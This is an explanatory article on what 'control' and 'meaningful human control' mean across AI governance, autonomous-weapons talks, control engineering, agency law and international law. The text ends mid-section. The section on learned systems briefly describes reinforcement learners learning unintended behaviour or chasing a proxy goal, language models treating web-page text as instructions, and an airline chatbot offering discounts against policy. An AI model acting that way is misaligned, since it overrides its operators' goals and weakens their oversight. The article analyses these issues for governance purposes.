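# What "control" means in AI governance, and why "meaningful human control" has no settled definition

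## Why does the word "control" cause confusion in AI governance?

AI governance covers the laws, treaties, technical standards and company policies on how people build and use artificial intelligence. Many of these texts rely on the word "control", usually to demand that people keep it when a machine takes over a task. The word already had several settled meanings in other fields, and people in different professions bring different meanings to the same discussion.

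Bryant Walker Smith (2016), in *Controlling Humans and Machines*, illustrated the problem with an automated car. People can reasonably understand "control" of such a car in different ways. An engineer might picture a real-time loop that keeps the car in its lane, in which sensors measure what the car is doing and actuators, the motors that turn the wheels and work the brakes, correct it. A lawyer might picture a broad grant of authority from the human to the machine, like the authority a client gives an agent, and think about who may decide and who answers for the decision. The public might imagine runaway cars and killer robots that nobody can stop.

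Smith, who teaches law and engineering at the University of South Carolina, offered this as an illustration and reported no survey to support it. Linell Letendre (2020), then dean of the faculty at the US Air Force Academy and previously a law professor there, described the same gap in *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. She wrote that lawyers' eyes glaze over when engineers turn to control theory, and that engineers stop listening at the first mention of international law.

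### Actor or action, checking or commandeering

Smith attributed the confusion to two features of the word. One is that its object can be an actor or an action. A taxi fleet manager who decides whether a car goes into service controls an actor, while someone who turns the steering wheel controls an action. A person can easily have the first kind of control without the second. For example, the manager may have complete say over the car's working hours but none over a particular lane change.

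The other feature is the effect of control, which can be to check or to commandeer. Checking something means limiting or stopping what it does. Commandeering it means directing it fully, which Smith noted implies a total authority that checking does not. A passenger with only a stop button can check the car but cannot commandeer it.

Machines can check people too, and this was the main subject of Smith's article. He listed smart locks on guns, launch codes for nuclear missiles, and geofencing, a virtual boundary that might keep a weapon from striking a hospital. Cars have equivalents in speed limiters and ignition locks that test the driver for alcohol. These devices reduce a person's control in the sense of commandeering but not in the sense of checking, because the soldier can still hold fire and the driver can still brake.

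The two effects can be hard to tell apart in practice, as Smith showed with the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that flies a search pattern over a wide area and dives into enemy radars. The same flight fits two descriptions. In one, the people who launch the Harpy begin an attack on a broad target and the weapon restricts that attack to radars, so the machine limits a human decision. In the other, the weapon picks the targets and carries out the attacks itself. Smith's distinctions help a reader work out which sense of "control" a speaker has in mind, but they aren't enough to determine how much control the crew had.

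### Ability and exercise

Smith added that being able to control something differs from actually controlling it. The distinction matters in road traffic law. The two main conventions, Geneva (1949) and Vienna (1968), say a driver must "at all times be able to control" the vehicle, which refers to an ability. In an earlier article (abstract on the website of Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society), Smith concluded that an automated car probably meets the 1949 requirement if a human can intervene in its operation.

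States later took a similar approach when they amended the 1968 convention. Under the amendment, drivers count as able to control their vehicles if they can override or switch off the systems that influence the driving. An override here is a person's ability to stop or replace a machine's action, whether or not the person ever uses it. The amendment also accepts systems that comply with international vehicle regulations, even if they don't permit an override. A driver can therefore satisfy a duty to be "able to control" a vehicle without exercising any control over the systems that influence the driving, and sometimes without being able to override them.

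Company law has a parallel. Congress deliberately left "control" undefined when it wrote US securities law in 1934. The Securities and Exchange Commission later adopted a broad definition based on having power, whether or not it is used.

### One trip and several answers

A hypothetical trip shows how widely the senses of "control" can differ. A woman gets into her automated car, enters an address across town and reads for twenty-five minutes while the car drives. The steering wheel and pedals work throughout, and she could take over by touching the brake, but she never does. If somebody writes the next day that the car was "under human control", whether that is true depends on whether "control" means being able to take over or actually doing the driving.

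| What "control" means | Is the sentence true? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Running the real-time loop | No | Software read the sensors and worked the steering and brakes |
| Holding authority over the trip | Yes | She chose the destination, and the car drove there on her behalf |
| The opposite of a runaway machine | Yes | The car went where she sent it, and she could have stopped it |
| Being able to override | Yes | The brake and the wheel worked the whole way |
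| Exercising control while the car moved | No | She read her book |

An engineer with the car's data log and a lawyer with the owner's manual could agree on every second of the journey and still disagree about whether she was in control. The answer also depends on what is being controlled. She had considerable control over the car (the actor), since she could send it anywhere or stop it, but she had only an unused power to intervene in any single lane change (an action).

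Now take out the wheel and the pedals, and leave her a screen on which she can change the destination or tell the car to stop. Governments have argued about this kind of car for years in the Global Forum for Road Traffic Safety, the UN body that administers the two conventions. In 2020 Smith, in *New Technologies and Old Treaties*, recorded three readings of the driver requirements that had emerged there:

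- Only a human who can steer, brake and accelerate is a driver able to control the vehicle. The woman with the screen fails this test.
- A human with strategic control, who can for example specify a destination or direct the car to stop, is also such a driver. She passes.
- The conventions do not contemplate automated driving, so the requirements do not apply to it and the question does not arise.

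This dispute is better evidence for Smith's diagnosis than the engineer, the lawyer and the runaway car. The participants were specialists, they were reading the same few words of treaty text, and the matter had been on their agenda since the beginning of the century. Some of the disagreement was probably strategic. Smith observed that participants take more interest in a reading when it leads to a solution they think they can get adopted, and he suggested that a country's legal tradition and the convention it had ratified might also influence its choice. But a government could choose a convenient reading only because "control" can be read in more than one way.

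### Automation, autonomy and the loop

Terms related to "control" also need care. Letendre defines automation as using a machine to carry out a particular process, often one that people used to do. Autonomy means that a system can operate independently for some period and make its own decisions without direct human supervision. The degree of autonomy can vary by mission, by part of a mission, or by subsystem. Product names don't reliably indicate how autonomous a system is. Tesla sells a driver assistance system called "Full Self-Driving" whose user must still watch the road. Smith's summary of his 2025 article, in the *Publications* list on his website, says the article documents a broad consensus, shared by Tesla, that "self-driving" correctly describes only systems whose users need not pay attention.

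An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage (attack) targets without further human intervention. Letendre took this definition from a 2012 US Department of Defense directive. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the weapon's operator may therefore not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where. With a remotely operated drone, by contrast, a human operator may make all the decisions about targets and force. Not all autonomous weapons rely on artificial intelligence.

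Three labels describe a person's role in a machine's decisions. A person "in the loop" must act before the machine does. A person "on the loop" watches and can intervene while the machine acts. A person "out of the loop" can do neither. The American directive has rough counterparts. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only the targets or target groups that a human operator has selected, so the operator is in the loop. A human-supervised autonomous weapon selects targets itself but is designed so that operators can step in and end an engagement, which puts them on the loop.

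Official usage is looser than the labels suggest. The Pentagon's 2011 plan for unmanned systems set out four levels of autonomy. Even at the highest level, "fully autonomous", a human could enter the loop in an emergency or change the system's goals, although perhaps only after a significant delay. Writers may therefore disagree about whether the same person is "out of the loop" or "on the loop".

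The British organisation Article 36 coined the remaining term, "meaningful human control", in *Killer Robots* (2013), where it asked the UK government to commit to such control over every individual attack. The word "meaningful" was meant to exclude empty forms of control. In a later briefing for members of parliament, Article 36 (2015) explained that control must involve more than a person pressing a button when a computer tells them to. In Smith's terms, the phrase falls somewhere between checking and commandeering. A combatant must do more to begin a lethal attack than fail to stop it, but the decision need not be absolute, and an automated system could also hold a veto.

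Smith did not think the phrase was impossible to define, but he worried that a definition would not remove the other meanings readers already attach to a word, and that the phrase's meaning could shift once people used it without its original qualifications. This had begun to happen within about a year. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), found that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks", and that some understood the phrase to mean control over weapon systems, or over a weapon's critical functions. An attack is an action, while a weapon system is closer to what Smith called an actor, so the phrase already had the ambiguity he would describe in 2016.

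### Why the wording matters

This ambiguity matters more in a government's or company's promises than in conversation. In March 2013 a British defence minister told the House of Lords that the operation of weapon systems "will always be under human control". Two years earlier, a doctrine note from his ministry had said that an unmanned aircraft that fires on the basis of its own sensors, without recourse to higher human authority, could be entirely legal if the controlling system properly applied the laws of war. The advocacy group Article 36 pointed out that nobody envisaged a fully autonomous weapon without a human setting at least some parameters of its mission. The minister's promise therefore excludes almost nothing if setting parameters counts as control, but it excludes the aircraft in the doctrine note if control means a human decision on each attack.

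Contracts, safety policies and statutes raise the same difficulty. A supplier who promises that an automated service will stay "under human control" may mean that someone can switch it off, while the customer expects a member of staff to approve each decision. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, and a court may one day have to decide whether an override that nobody had time to use meets that requirement.

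The most prominent current case is the negotiation over autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that bans or restricts arms with excessive or indiscriminate effects. A group of governmental experts has drafted possible elements of an agreement. The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair asked delegations during the drafting whether people could sometimes exercise that control indirectly, for instance before the weapon selects its target. If they could, the phrase would allow something close to what the British doctrine note allowed.

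Not all delegations read the text the same way. In an August 2026 working paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) described the relevant paragraph as a requirement, with specific measures that give practical guidance. The following month, Turkey's delegate gave a narrower reading. According to a UN transcript, he or she said that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standards, and that nobody should read them as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. The experts still adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as their chair told a preparatory committee, according to another UN transcript. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that in November the treaty's member states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to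 binding rules. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a text, including one that settles what "control" requires.

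## What does control mean to an engineer?

Engineers use "control" in a narrower sense than treaty negotiators do. The textbook *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2006) defines it as the use of algorithms and feedback in engineered systems. Feedback means that two systems influence each other. For example, a heater warms a room, and the room's temperature makes a thermostat switch the heater on or off. In a control loop, a controller acts on a process, measures the result and uses that measurement to correct its next action.

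### The parts of a control loop

Cruise control, which holds a car at a steady speed, has every part of a control loop. The driver chooses a speed, called the reference or setpoint, and a sensor measures the car's actual speed. The error is the reference minus the measured speed. The controller, usually a small computer, uses the error to calculate how hard the engine should push, and the actuator, here the throttle, delivers that push. The car is the plant, the term for whatever the controller acts on. A disturbance is an influence on the plant that the controller does not set. *Introduction to Control* (Bernhardsson, 2020) gives the slope of the road as the main disturbance for cruise control. Wind is another.

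This loop is closed because the sensor's reading goes back to the controller. In open-loop control, which Bernhardsson describes as making a plan and executing it, no reading goes back. The textbook chapter *Introduction to Control Systems* gives the example of a toaster, which heats for a set time even if the bread is burning. Its example of a closed loop is a person who steers a car by watching the road. If she shuts her eyes, the loop becomes open, even though she can still turn the wheel.

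### A cruise control in numbers

The numbers in this example are invented, and the physics is simplified. A car has a mass of 1,000 kg. Drag holds it back with a force of 50 newtons (N) for each metre per second of speed. The driver wants to travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h). Drag at that speed is 1,500 N, so the engine must push with the same force to hold that speed.

An open-loop design would fix the push at 1,500 N. On a flat road the car would settle at 30 m/s. On a hill that adds 500 N of resistance, only 1,000 N would be left to overcome drag, and the car would slow to 20 m/s. The design does not measure speed, so it could not correct the loss.

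A closed-loop design could use proportional control, in which the push is proportional to the error. Suppose the controller applies 500 N for each m/s by which the car falls short, a figure that engineers call the gain. If v is the speed and d is the resistance of any hill, Newton's second law gives:

1,000 × dv/dt = 500 × (30 − v) − 50 × v − d

The car's speed settles when the right-hand side is zero. On the flat that happens at 15,000 ÷ 550, or about 27.3 m/s, and on the hill at 14,500 ÷ 550, or about 26.4 m/s. The hill now slows the car by 0.9 m/s instead of 10.

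However long she waits, the car won't reach 30 m/s, because at that speed the error would be zero, so the push would be zero too, and the car would slow down. It settles at 27.3 m/s, where the error of 2.7 m/s produces the 1,364 N needed to balance the drag. A higher gain reduces the error but doesn't eliminate it, and can make a system oscillate. In one example from the second edition of Åström and Murray's textbook *Feedback Systems* (2020), raising the gain from 1 to 5 cut the remaining error from 50% to 17%, but a gain of 8 made the system unstable.

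Integral action removes the gap. The controller keeps a running total of the error and adds a push proportional to that total. Speed error added up over time is a distance, here how far the car has fallen behind an imaginary car that has held 30 m/s since the integral action began. Suppose each metre adds 50 N. A car that had settled at 27.3 m/s falls about 2.7 metres behind in the first second, which adds about 135 N, so it speeds up. The total keeps growing as long as the car is below 30 m/s. After half a minute the car is within about 0.1 m/s of the target, and it levels off at 30 m/s when it is 30 metres behind, because 30 × 50 N is the 1,500 N needed to hold that speed. On the hill it falls another 10 metres behind and then returns to 30 m/s.

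Åström and Murray prove the general result by contradiction. They assume that the push and the error both settle at constant values. If the error settled at anything other than zero, the running total of the error would grow forever and so would the push, which contradicts the assumption. The error must therefore settle at zero. The proof requires a steady state, but it holds even if the plant is nonlinear and the engineer doesn't know how much drag there is.

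Integral action eliminates only the measured error. If the speedometer reads 2 m/s too high, it will hold the car at 28 m/s while the display shows 30. Letendre pointed out to lawyers that robots in general share this feature, because a controller bases its decisions on a representation built from sensor data, which may differ from reality.

### When the reading arrives late

Suppose the controller has no integral action and receives each speed reading some seconds late. After a dip in speed, it keeps pushing hard when the car has already recovered, so the car overshoots. The controller then eases off for too long and the car slows again. If the delay is short, these swings shrink and the speed settles, but if it is long enough, they grow and the loop is unstable.

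At the boundary between the two cases, the speed swings by the same amount for ever. Putting such a swing into the equation above, with an angular frequency ω and a delay of τ seconds, gives two conditions:

50 + 500 × cos(ωτ) = 0

1,000 × ω = 500 × sin(ωτ)

The first gives ωτ ≈ 1.67, and the second then gives ω ≈ 0.497 radians per second. Dividing ωτ by ω gives a delay of about 3.4 seconds, and this loop is unstable with any longer delay. At the boundary, one full swing takes 12.6 seconds, so the delay is slightly more than a quarter of a cycle. The controller therefore responds to the lowest speed when the car is already gaining speed through the middle of its swing, and the extra push makes the swing bigger. In a real car, the swings would grow until the engine and brakes reached their limits.

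A lower gain tolerates more delay, but the car ends up further from the target:

| Push per m/s of error | Speed on the flat | Speed on the hill | Longest delay before instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 N | 15.0 m/s | 10.0 m/s | No limit |
| 100 N | 20.0 m/s | 16.7 m/s | 24.2 s |
| 500 N | 27.3 m/s | 26.4 m/s | 3.4 s |
| 2,000 N | 29.3 m/s | 29.0 m/s | 0.8 s |

Integral action has a drawback here too. With the 50 N per metre used earlier, it lowers the limit in the third row from 3.4 seconds to about 2.9.

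The arithmetic is the same if the delay comes from a person. Suppose an operator watches the speed on a screen, takes four seconds to react, and adjusts the throttle by the controller's rule of 500 N per m/s. Her display works, she has full authority over the throttle, and she responds to every reading. She has closed the loop, but she isn't controlling the car's speed, which swings more and more widely. She could restore stability by making gentler corrections or by waiting for each one to take effect, but she would then respond more slowly to hills. A diagram that shows a person in the loop is therefore weak evidence of control unless it also gives the timings.

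Engineers deal with delay routinely. Åström and Murray point out that a good thermostat switches the heater off before the room reaches the chosen temperature, because the heater and the sensor both lag. They describe a harder case of this problem on the internet, where information about the state of the network reaches controllers late and the delays vary.

### Controllability and observability

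Delay affects how well a particular controller performs. Around 1960, the engineer Rudolf Kálmán introduced two concepts that instead concern what any controller could achieve with a given set of inputs and sensors. Both rely on a system's state, meaning the numbers that, together with future inputs, determine what the system will do next. For a car on a straight road, the state can be its position and velocity.

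A system is controllable if the available inputs can bring it from any state to any other in finite time. It is observable if someone can work out its state from its measured outputs. For linear systems there is a simple test of each. Write the rate of change of the state x as Ax + Bu, where u is the input, and write the measurement as Cx. The car in the example has these matrices:

```
A = | 0    1    |      B = | 0     |
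    | 0   -0.05 |          | 0.001 |
```

The top row of A means that position changes at the rate given by velocity. The bottom row means that drag removes 5% of the velocity per second. B means that each newton of push adds 0.001 m/s to the velocity every second and does not directly change position.

To test controllability, an engineer puts B beside the product AB and finds the rank of the result, which is the number of columns that are not combinations of the others. Here the columns are (0, 0.001) and (0.001, −0.00005). Neither is a multiple of the other, so the rank is two, the same as the number of states, and the car is controllable. Physically, the push changes the velocity directly and the position through the velocity.

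A system can fail this test even when its input works. Suppose one throttle signal goes to two identical cars, and the state is their two speeds. Then B is (0.001, 0.001) and AB is −0.05 times B, so the rank is one. No signal can make one car faster than the other, and any initial difference in speed fades regardless of the signal.

The observability test puts C above CA and counts independent rows in the same way. If the sensor measures position, the rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the rank is two, and the car is observable, because successive positions give the velocity. If the sensor measures only speed, the rows are (0, 1) and (0, −0.05) and the rank is one, so even perfect speed readings cannot show where the car is. Cruise control still works because it only needs the speed, but a system meant to stop at a particular junction would need another sensor.

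Controllability is a weaker property than the word suggests. The car can reach the 500-metre mark at 30 m/s, but it cannot stay in that state because its position keeps changing. The rank test also sets no limit on the engine's force. And a system is controllable whether or not anyone is using its inputs, so this definition, like the driver's duty in the road traffic conventions, is based on the ability to control rather than the exercise of it.

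### Dennett's definition in words

In 1984, the philosopher Daniel Dennett gave a verbal definition of control that resembles controllability: A controls B if and only if A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants. *What does "Meaningful Human Control" mean?*, part of a training tool for Britain's Ministry of Defence, quotes this definition and divides it into an intention about what B should do and an ability to make B do it.

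Dennett's definition differs from the rank test in two ways. It includes a controller, A, with wants, while controllability describes only a system and its inputs. It also limits the requirement to B's normal range of states, so a driver can control a car that she cannot make fly. The training tool adds a condition about knowledge, drawn from Deane Baker's work on autonomous weapons. If a device has an unlabelled off switch, only a user who knows about the switch has control, even though the rank test's matrices A and B would be the same for a user who doesn't.

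By Dennett's definition, the woman who read her book in the automated car controlled where it went, because she could have redirected it at any time. The operator with the four-second reaction time does not control her car's speed, at least while she keeps to her rule, because she wants 30 m/s and cannot get the car to stay there. In his later lecture *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, Dennett (2019) used remote control and ballistic trajectories to show that causing something is different from controlling it. Someone who throws a stone causes it to land where it does but cannot change its path after letting go, whereas the pilot of a remotely operated drone can still steer it in flight.

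### Supervisory control

A person too slow to run a control loop may still be able to manage one. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed the idea of supervisory control, in which a person sets goals and limits for a machine and watches it run the fast loop. The idea grew partly out of his work with William Ferrell in the 1960s on operating robot arms in space. A radio signal takes about 2.6 seconds to travel to the moon and back, and operators facing delays like this learned to move the arm a little, wait for the result, and move it again. With a computer beside the arm to run the loop, the operator could send goals instead of movements.

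The cruise control shows why this helps. Without integral action, a driver who sets the dial to 30 m/s gets 27.3. If she notices and turns the dial to 33, the car settles at 30 on the flat, and on the hill she can restore 30 m/s by turning the dial to 34. The fast loop settles within about ten seconds, so one correction every half minute is enough, and a four-second reaction time does no harm. She is doing the job of integral action by hand. According to Åström and Murray, operators of early industrial controllers did the same by adjusting a "reset value", until the invention of automatic reset made the manual adjustment unnecessary.

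Modern control systems often have several such layers. Upper controllers pass setpoints to simpler ones connected directly to the sensors and actuators. Åström and Murray warn that the performance of the whole system depends critically on the lowest layer. A supervisor can choose good goals and still get bad results from a badly tuned loop she never sees. She may also share the initiative with the machine. At the "human supervised" level of the Pentagon's 2011 scheme, which Letendre reproduces, both the person and the system can start actions, but the system can do so only within its current tasks.

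### People as parts of the system

Setting goals is one of several roles a person can have. The table compares a car with an invented website that uses software to remove fraudulent adverts.

| Part of the loop | A person in a car | A person at the website |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-setter | A driver who sets the cruising speed | A manager who decides how much fraud is tolerable |
| Sensor | A passenger who reads out the speed | A reviewer who checks a sample of adverts |
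| Controller | A driver who works the pedals herself | An analyst who adjusts the filter each week |
| Actuator | A driver who obeys a navigation system | A clerk who deletes the adverts on the software's list |
| Disturbance | A pedestrian who steps into the road | A fraudster who rewrites adverts to evade the filter |

The equations are the same whether a part is human or mechanical. They include how quickly and accurately each part responds, but not a person's rank or sense of being in charge. Similarly, Smith suggested that people who assess lethal force should treat humans as elements of a system rather than as its users. He thought this would draw more attention to people other than whoever begins an attack, including the system's designers.

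The table also shows that the statement "a human is in the loop" may convey little, because both the clerk who deletes adverts and the fraudster are in the loop.

### Requisite variety

A participant in the right position may still have too few options. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who helped found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, described this limit in 1956 as the law of requisite variety. Variety is the number of different states or actions available. Under the law, a regulator needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces. Suppose there are twelve possible disturbances, and no two lead to the same outcome if the regulator responds to them in the same way. A regulator with three responses cannot reduce the number of possible outcomes below four, and it would need twelve responses to guarantee a single outcome.

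The car meets the same limit when its engine runs out of force. If the engine can push with at most 2,000 N, it can hold 30 m/s on a hill that adds 500 N, but on one that adds 800 N the car will slow to 24 m/s however good the controller is. Integral action can make this worse, because the running total of the speed error keeps growing during the climb and the car then overshoots its set speed. python-control's *Cruise control* demonstrates this effect and the "windup protection" that engineers use against it. Force is only one kind of variety. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) also includes how often a system can intervene and whether its decision-making uses all the power it has.

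The law helps explain why a stop button is sometimes enough. A passenger with a stop button has two responses, pressing it and not pressing it. If it is always acceptable for the car to be stationary, those two are enough. In the fast lane of a motorway, where stopping may cause a crash, she would need others, such as changing lanes or slowing gradually. Restraining a machine generally takes less variety than taking it over, but how much less depends on whether stopping is safe.

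### What the engineering sense leaves out

The cruise control would hold 30 m/s past a school as accurately as on a motorway. The reference enters the equation as a number, and nothing in the equation tests whether it is a good one. The car also responds the same way whoever sets that number, whether its owner, a child playing with the dial or an intruder who has broken into its software. If the car hits someone, an engineer can use the loop to work out which part failed, but not who should pay compensation or face prosecution. A loop can work exactly as its designers intended even if no one had the right to set its goal and no one has accepted responsibility for the result.

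Unlike most plants, people also have a claim to set the goals themselves. In an essay that discusses Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, Milton Mueller suggests that decisions about controlling people differ in type from decisions about controlling machines, because feedback from the "controlled" people should itself exert control. An election is feedback in this sense because it can replace the government and its aims, whereas a thermostat's reading cannot change the temperature that the householder wants.

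Chin and colleagues conclude that the engineering definitions are too narrow for discussing AI and society. A school teacher or a political party can be in control without the physical interventions that control engineers have in mind. They also find that existing definitions describe a process for achieving a desired outcome but seldom connect it to why anyone desires that outcome. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which makes choosing goals part of control. This fills a gap but makes control harder to measure, because they leave the meaning of "plausibly" and "reliably" to the context and to whoever sets the goal.

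### Learned systems

The designer of the cruise control chose its goal, knew both of its states and wrote down its equations. Developers of a learned system, such as a chatbot, do this only in part. They set up a training process in which the software adjusts itself over many examples or attempts. Letendre describes a robot as learning when it uses new information to do a task in a way that nobody specifically programmed. She also notes that in reinforcement learning, which rewards good results and penalises bad ones, the robot may fail to credit an action that contributed to a success if the two are far apart in time or space. The robot may therefore learn something other than the behaviour its developers meant to reward.

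The parts of the loop are then harder to identify. The goal may be vague or unstated, as Chin and colleagues observe, and a system may pursue a measurable stand-in for it. A company may want its chatbot to be helpful, but no instrument can measure the gap between actual and desired helpfulness. The state is also hard to specify. A large language model computes with billions of numbers, and nobody has found a short list of them that describes its state the way position and velocity describe a moving object's, so nobody can write down the matrices needed for the rank test. The signals are hard to separate too. In the car, the goal is set with a dial and the disturbance comes from the road. A language model that reads web pages receives instructions, information about the world and hostile interference all as text, and it may treat a sentence on a web page as a new instruction.

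Full controllability may not be desirable. If anyone could drive a chatbot into any state by typing, people who want help with a crime could control it too. Its developers want only some people to be able to direct it, and only within some range of behaviour. Unlike the rank test, Dennett's definition can express this, because it includes a controller, A, and a normal range of states.

An engineer could still reply that feedback is valuable because it works on plants that people understand poorly. Integral action brings the car to 30 m/s even if the engineer doesn't know the drag. Similarly, a company can put a feedback loop around a chatbot whose workings nobody can explain, by checking samples of its answers and restricting it when too many are wrong. The company doesn't need a full description of the chatbot's state, but it does need to measure the error quickly and accurately and respond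 in a way that reliably reduces it. Sometimes that is feasible. Chin and colleagues cite an Air Canada chatbot that offered discounts against company policy, and a business can compare an offer with its policy before a customer sees it. But when the goal is helpful or harmless answers, people usually have to judge the error case by case, and they may be slow or disagree.

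## What does control mean to a lawyer?

Lawyers mostly use "control" to decide who answers for what somebody else did. If a court finds that a company controlled a driver, it can make the company pay for a crash the driver caused. Lawyers call this attribution, which means treating one party's conduct as another's. How much control a court requires depends on the legal consequence of finding it, which may be an order to pay damages, a prison sentence or the right to salvage a wreck.

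### Principals and agents

In agency law, an agent acts on behalf of another person, called the principal. A gallery owner who sends a buyer to bid at an auction is a principal, and the buyer is her agent. If the buyer's bid wins, the gallery owner owes the price as though she had made the bid herself.

American courts often follow the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of case law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a fiduciary relationship, agreed to by both sides, in which the agent acts for the principal and under the principal's control. "Fiduciary" means that the agent owes a duty of loyalty and must put the principal's interests first.

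Without control there is no agency, even if one party pays the other. Deborah DeMott, a law professor at Duke University who was the Restatement's Reporter, or chief drafter, gives an example in *Agency Law in Cyberspace*. In *Batzel v. Smith*, a woman sued over a website message that accused her of owning looted paintings. A company had paid $8,000 to sponsor the site. All the judges agreed that the sponsor was not liable for the website operator's actions, because the sponsorship agreement gave it no right to control what the operator published. DeMott's *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law* describes a similar result in the US Supreme Court in 2013. Campaigners who had won a ballot initiative in California wanted to defend it in federal court when state officials would not. The majority held that they were not the state's agents, because they owed California no fiduciary duties and neither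 the state nor its citizens controlled how they ran the case.

The control that makes someone a principal can be slight. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) quotes a comment in the Restatement that the principal must keep the capacity to assess the agent's performance, give instructions and end the relationship. She doesn't have to use that capacity, so the gallery owner is still the principal if she sleeps through the auction. She can also change her instructions halfway or dismiss the buyer, even if that breaks their contract. According to another comment, quoted in *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026), a principal's control will be incomplete in practice because "no agent is an automaton who mindlessly but perfectly executes commands". If the buyer ignores her instructions, the gallery owner has lost control of the buyer by Dennett's definition, but in law she is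 still the principal and the buyer has broken a duty to her.

Agents also have to fill gaps in their instructions. In an example from Desai and Riedl, a manager tells an assistant at 3 p.m. that an urgent document must reach an office 250 miles away by 9 a.m. the next day, then picks up the phone. The assistant pays $150 for a courier, although two other services cost $100 and $75. Desai and Riedl think the assistant probably had authority to do this, because someone in that position could reasonably believe the manager would approve. The manager has to repay the $150 even though she set only the goal and left the means open.

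A principal may even have to honour a deal that it forbade. In a 1917 case that DeMott recounts, Thomas Edison's record company sent an agent to hire singers for recitals that compared live voices with recordings. The company had told him to promise payment only out of each recital's revenue, but he promised it unconditionally, as was normal in the trade. The court held the company to his promise because the singers had no reason to suspect an unusual limit. Lawyers call this apparent authority. Whether it exists depends on what the principal's own conduct led outsiders reasonably to believe, and the principal's actual control over the agent doesn't decide it.

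### Employees and contractors

A principal isn't usually liable for an agent's accidents. Under the Restatement, though, an employer must pay for wrongs its employees commit within the scope of employment, and an agent counts as an employee if the principal has at least the right to control the "manner and means" of the work. A homeowner can tell an estate agent what price to accept but not how to drive to viewings, so she generally owes nothing if the agent hits a cyclist on the way. A pizzeria that has the right to tell its driver which route to take and when to leave can be liable if she hits someone while delivering, even if it always lets her choose.

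The wording has changed as work has changed. The *Restatement of the Law (Second) Agency* (1958) defined a master as someone who controlled, or had the right to control, a servant's "physical conduct". The newer phrase, "manner and means", better suits the work of an accountant or a programmer. Neither version requires the employer to watch the work as it happens.

Courts apply the control test differently. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *4.4 Agent and Principal*, last updated in July 2026, defines every agent as someone whose manner and means of work another person controls or has the right to control. The Restatement applies that test only to employees. Taken literally, the instruction would exclude the estate agent, whom the Restatement counts as an agent. According to the case note *Engler v. Gulf Interstate Engineering, Inc. and the Role of Control*, Arizona courts used "control"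 inconsistently in deciding when employers must pay until the state's supreme court adopted the Restatement's approach and made control the primary test.

DeMott explains that courts decide whether a relationship is an agency by looking at how it works, not at what the companies call it. An agreement that sets up the structure of an agency therefore creates one, even if it includes a sentence denying this.

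### Thresholds that move with the purpose

International law has two well-known tests for when a state is responsible for an armed group's acts. In the 1980s the United States financed, trained and armed the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. Nicaragua asked the International Court of Justice to treat the contras' violations of the laws of war as American acts. In 1986 the court held the United States responsible for its own conduct, including laying mines in Nicaraguan ports, but not for the contras' violations. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which those violations took place. The court found that providing money, weapons and training, and even helping to choose targets, did not meet that test.

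The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a looser test in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. Some of the charges against him applied only to an international conflict, so the judges had to decide whether the Bosnian Serb army was fighting on behalf of the Yugoslav government in Belgrade. In 1999 the appeals chamber held that "overall control" was enough, and that the conflict was therefore international. Under this test, the government had to help organise or plan the army's military activity, as well as pay for and equip it, but it did not have to order any particular operation.

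Smith cites the two cases as a disagreement about how much control is enough, but the courts were also answering different questions. In 2007, in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, the International Court of Justice kept effective control as the test of a state's responsibility. It added that overall control might well be suitable for deciding whether a conflict is international. Holding a state responsible for a massacre it did not order is a serious matter, and a demanding test guards against doing so too easily. Classifying a conflict as international mainly decides which protections people have, so a demanding test there would leave more people without protection.

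The phrase "effective control" has another meaning in criminal law. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, a military commander can be guilty of crimes committed by forces under his or her effective command and control. The prosecution must show that the commander knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent them, stop them or report them to the authorities. Judges have generally taken effective control to mean the material ability to prevent or punish the crimes. A general can therefore be convicted over a massacre that he or she could have stopped but neither ordered nor planned, even though the same influence over a rebel group would not meet the Nicaragua test for a state.

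US securities law has an even broader test. In a report that Smith quotes, the congressional committee behind the 1934 statute explained that it had left "control" undefined because people could exert it in too many ways to list, including through shares, leases, contracts and agency. Sometimes much less than half of a company's stock was enough. The Securities and Exchange Commission later defined control as possessing, directly or indirectly, the power to direct a company's management and policies. A person who controls a company that breaks the securities laws is liable along with it, unless that person acted in good faith and did not induce the violation. With a narrower definition, investors would have known where the line was, and also how to stay just outside it. The broad definition leaves more uncertainty, because courts decide case by case who has control. Federal appeals courts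 have also differed over whether a plaintiff must show that the defendant used that control.

### Possession through a robot

In one American case, a court applied a test of control much like an engineer's. Robohub's *American law needs a reboot when it comes to robots* (2016) recounts the case from a paper by the law professor Ryan Calo. About 130 years after the steamship Central America sank in the Atlantic, a salvage company, the Columbus-America Discovery Group, found the wreck and asked a court to keep its rivals away. The first salvor to take possession could exclude others and claim much of the value of the cargo. Salvors normally took possession by sending down divers or raising the ship, but this one lay nearly a mile and a half below the surface, and the company had sent robots instead.

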